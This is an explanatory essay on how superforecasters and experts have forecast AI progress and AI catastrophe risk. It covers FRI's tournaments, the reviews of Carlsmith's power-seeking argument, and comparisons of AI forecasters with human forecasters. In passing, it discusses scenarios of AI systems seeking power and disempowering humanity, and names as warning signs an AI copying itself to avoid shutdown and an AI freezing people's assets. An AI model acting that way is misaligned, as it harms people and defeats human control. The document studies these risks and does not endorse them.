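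### Sentinel and Arb Research

Sempere went on to Sentinel, which looks for early signs of large catastrophes in time to prevent or limit them. Samotsvety made its October 2024 forecasts partly to guide that work. Members gave a 21% chance that something missing from their long list of dangers would kill more than a million people in a year, almost as high as their figure for war. One member found this worrying because probabilities are only as good as the list of possibilities they are based on. The high figure is also a reason to keep watch and to give the early warnings that Michael Story values.

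Yagudin runs Arb Research, and some of its projects are about forecasting. He and his colleague Gavin Leech wrote the 2022 review of the claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts.

### Malcolm Murray

Malcolm Murray read about the Good Judgment Project in a newspaper column, joined for its third season, finished in the top 2% and became a superforecaster. He kept forecasting when the company Good Judgment took over from the project. In its *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray*, he said he had moved full-time into AI risk about two and a half years earlier. He is research lead at SaferAI, which advises governments and AI companies on managing risk, and leads work on a chapter of the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by about 100 experts.

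Murray runs Delphi studies, in which experts estimate a risk, explain their reasons, read one another's explanations and then revise their estimates. He lets participants discuss the question as a group and asks them to write reasons that others can use, as Good Judgment's teams did. In one session, a superforecaster challenged the thinking of experts on cyber and biological risks. Murray would also like to try standing teams of critics and defenders, which Good Judgment uses.

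These habits are easier to carry over than the scoring behind them. The Good Judgment Project could pick its best people because hundreds of questions closed within months. Experts on AI-assisted bioweapons don't get that kind of feedback. Discussion may still help them find mistakes in each other's reasoning, but the tournament's evidence that teams are more accurate came from questions with known answers.

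Murray distinguishes forecasting, which starts from how often similar things have happened and then adjusts, from the bold predictions common in AI. He cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job within five years. Murray says that ten years later, AI does only a small part of the job better than people do.

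### Robert de Neufville and the AI forecasters

Robert de Neufville, the superforecaster who interviewed Story and works with the Swift Centre, also works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026), he thought they were close.

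De Neufville had come to believe that human judgment matters less than he used to think. People often use judgment as a shortcut when proper analysis would take too long, and an AI system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files. He still sees flaws, including overconfidence, mistakes with probability and trouble reading some web pages. He has a stake in the company's success, but he described Preseen's third place in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup as more like an exhibition result than a stringent test.

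ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) continuing test of AI forecasters, provides better evidence. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. For the best system, from Cassi AI, the one-sided p-value was 0.41, so a gap at least that large would be common even if the two were equally accurate. This result doesn't prove that they are equally accurate, and FRI said only that parity was likely.

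Warren Hatch, Good Judgment Inc's chief executive, objected in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the superforecasters' answers were two years old and that the newer AI systems had faced entirely different questions. FRI adjusts statistically for these differences, but admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment added in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to its method. It also noted that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices the model was shown, so some systems may mostly be copying the market.

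These criticisms are fair, even though Good Judgment sells human forecasts. FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Hatch wants people and AI to answer the same questions at the same time, and says no leading AI company has accepted his invitation.

Metaculus already runs a contest like that, though with its own professional forecasters instead of superforecasters. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten of them beat a team of the ten best bots in summer 2026 by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two sides were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (two-sided p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points per question.

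On ordinary short-term questions, the best AI systems roughly match very good human forecasters, but nobody has yet tested them properly against superforecasters working as a team. Conditional forecasts, which Story thinks clients need most, are harder for AI. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, FRI found in about late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on them, and experts there still considered the systems behind top superforecasters a year later. FRI is now studying the problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

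## What did Good Judgment's methods yield on AI risk, and how accurate were the forecasts?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has made most of the attempts to apply Good Judgment's methods to AI risk. Tetlock co-founded both FRI and Good Judgment Inc, but they are separate organisations, and superforecasters appear in FRI's studies mainly as participants. FRI also looks for ways to reward honest forecasts about the distant future, according to *About FRI*.

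Good Judgment could score its forecasters because its questions closed quickly, but nobody can score a forecast of human extinction by 2100 in time to use it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Researchers can score short-term questions quickly, but the answers may have little to do with the long-term risk.

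### The Carlsmith reviews

Good Judgment Inc's own project examined Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which Samotsvety had also discussed. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where Carlsmith worked, paid the company $231,000 to have superforecasters review the report. The superforecasters first worked alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, and made their last updates in May 2023.

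Carlsmith's argument has six premises, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build AI systems with advanced abilities that plan and understand their strategic position | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than attractive ones that do | 40% | 58% |
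| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This ends with nearly all humans permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' probabilities for Carlsmith's first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for his own, but they thought the later premises were much less likely than he did.

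Their medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%. The product of the medians doesn't have to equal the median of the products. Suppose three people judge two premises. The first answers 90% and 10%, the second 10% and 90%, and the third 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%. But the three people's own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%.

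The superforecasters also answered some questions without the premises. They estimated a 40% chance that AGI would arrive by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200.

Carlsmith became somewhat more sceptical of his own estimate but did not change it much. He hadn't found the written arguments persuasive, and he wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on long-term questions. He also thought the last premise was largely a matter of ethics. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% for that premise with his 95% would raise their overall estimate from 1% to roughly 2.4%.

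### The 2022 tournament

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts on AI, other threats or existential risk in general. Participants forecast alone, then debated in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how FRI then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round. FRI offered bonuses for persuasive explanations.

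FRI used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. FRI could check those predictions about other participants without waiting decades.

In Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's version of reciprocal scoring, organisers randomly divide top forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. If the teams can't collude and each expects the other to think carefully, the best strategy is to think carefully too. Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the idea on questions with checkable answers in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). Forecasters scored this way were as accurate as those scored in the ordinary way, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. But reciprocal scoring can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. If both teams wrongly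 expect slow progress in AI, each scores well by predicting that the other expects it.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reported these medians. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
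| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Few people changed their minds, despite the bonuses for persuasion. Yet both groups gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as one from AI.

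Participants who did well at reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' forecasts, gave lower estimates of risk. The best fifth of the superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the best fifth of the experts put it at 0.24%. The best fifth of the AI experts was only five people. These results would favour the lower figures if skill at predicting forecasts carries over to predicting events decades away, but nobody knows whether it does. The superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar suggests this may be because superforecasters are a small social group and often discuss forecasts with one another.

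### Effort and selection

Some participants complained about the quality of the debate. One, who said FRI had apparently misclassified them as a superforecaster, reported that only about a third of their group joined in. Another had seen people give an event a higher chance by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. A superforecaster who was more worried than most said that many colleagues dismissed recent progress in AI as hype, and that the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. A participant on the other side thought most people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning.

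These are anecdotes from a few groups, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The choice of experts is a more serious problem. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, according to figures from the full report that readers quoted in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The 3% is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

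The way FRI asked the questions may also have affected the answers. Its background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when FRI asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. An FRI employee expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, who were more used to such questions. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter for estimates below 1%.

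### Eight weeks of argument

FRI tested whether a longer and more focused debate would bring the two sides closer to agreement. In April and May 2023 it recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts recommended by Open Philanthropy staff and other effective altruists. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

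The sceptics' median forecast of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 started at 0.10%, and the concerned group's started at 25%. Eight weeks later they were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said the arguments had not caused their changes. The Forecasting Research Institute took this as moderate evidence that lack of effort and misunderstanding don't explain the disagreement. It found that each side could summarise the other's case well. However, one reader noticed that the sceptics had left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

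The concerned group and the sceptics both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing, and the concerned group gave 40%.

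The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to many large mammals. It also put more trust in long theoretical arguments. One reader pointed out that anyone predicting something unprecedented has to rely on such arguments. Another agreed, but thought that an argument that doesn't persuade people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough, especially when the people making it want their work to be important.

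### Conditional trees

The two sides also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was evaluators discovering that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected that learning whether this happened would close only about 1.2 points of their 22.7-point gap.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched for such questions more systematically. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of extinction risk, and wrote 75 questions from the answers. Eight forecasters, seven of them official Good Judgment superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their views.

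The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which depends on how far a forecaster expects to move once the answer is known. For a simplified example, suppose someone puts extinction at 1%. An event with a 10% chance of happening would raise that to 5%, and its absence would lower it to about 0.56%. The expected movement is

0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.44 ≈ 0.8 percentage points.

An event that would raise the estimate to 50% but has a 0.1% chance of happening gives an expected movement of about 0.1 points. The event would be far more alarming, but asking about it is less useful.

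Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). One was whether AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. It scored 3.55% of the maximum possible value, while the highest-scoring popular question scored 0.28%.

These scores measure how forecasters expected to react, often after only a brief look at the question, and nobody knows whether they will. The method was also labor-intensive, requiring more than 20 interviews. But McCaslin and colleagues found a difference consistent with the eight-week debate. Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harms and cared less than the experts about whether researchers could align AI.

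### How accurate were the forecasts about AI?

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, counting separate dates as separate questions. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the progress AI actually made.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
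|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The four results are not independent, because all of them depended on how quickly language models improved after 2022. The experts may also have done better partly because they were generally optimistic about technology, which made their forecasts less accurate on other topics. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

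Across all closed questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical participant easily beat members of the public but lost to two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the group's median greatly improved accuracy, as it had in the Good Judgment Project, but the median still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

From 2021 to 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of AI test scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters from Hypermind, a separate company from Good Judgment, underestimated progress the most. They continued to do so in the second year, when machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved.

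Superforecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after 2022. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and they were badly wrong about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026.

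Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so the results favor his argument, but he also reported that his own forecasts had been too slow. Not every group did badly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%. The result was 40.7%. The respondents were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. They were not a sample of superforecasters, and they forecast over a much shorter period than the tournament's participants did.

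Superforecasters have since changed their minds faster than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys both groups through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In late 2025, FRI's *Introducing LEAP* reported few differences between them, though where they differed, experts tended to expect more progress. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that by spring 2026 superforecasters expected AGI slightly earlier than experts, with a median of 2047 against 2050. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than experts expected. Being willing to update was one of the habits that made superforecasters accurate on geopolitics, but on AI they were too slow to do so for several years.

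### A virology test

A 2025 Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) study of biological risk linked a forecast of AI's abilities to a forecast of harm. It asked 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers. Most participants did not expect AI to match such a team before 2030. But *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, in a test by FRI and the biosecurity group SecureBio.

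Taken at face value, the experts' forecasts implied that they should have raised their estimate of the risk about fivefold within months. They might reasonably have raised it less, since answering questions about experiments is easier than carrying them out. They also thought safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, they put the risk at 1.25%, but only 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

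The outcome in 2028 won't show which figure was right. Even if the risk is 1.5%, there is a 98.5% chance that no such epidemic happens that year.

### Do the misses discredit the low extinction figures?

If superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress, their 0.38% chance of extinction may also be too low. Slower progress would leave fewer years before 2100 in which a dangerous system could exist, and more time to prepare. Some tournament participants relied on that extra time when they argued that AI safety research would grow and that regulation would work. The sceptics in the eight-week debate started from the assumption that the world changes slowly, which is weaker for AI than it seemed in 2023.

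But predicting AI's capabilities is different from predicting whether it will cause a catastrophe. Other arguments for a low figure had little to do with speed, such as the difficulty of killing people in remote places and the likelihood that humans would fight back. In the Carlsmith reviews, superforecasters thought advanced AI was more likely than Carlsmith did but still gave a lower chance of disaster. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large impact on GDP or employment by now.

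FRI's survey after the tournament gives a rough idea of how much slow timelines mattered. FRI asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, still far below the experts' median, which rose from 2% to 6%. The new question did not specify AI as the cause, so AI's share could be smaller. On the other hand, AGI in 2030 would leave much less time to prepare, and nobody asked participants about that scenario.

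FRI also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and how worried they were about the long term. The superforecasters' records and the experts' better forecasts of test scores therefore give little support to their respective estimates of 0.38% and 3%. The misses are a good reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate, perhaps several times over, but not to replace it with that of a small group of experts who were unusually likely to be involved in effective altruism. Since superforecasters now expect AGI at least as early as experts do, asking them about extinction again would show how much of their optimism depended on expecting slow progress.
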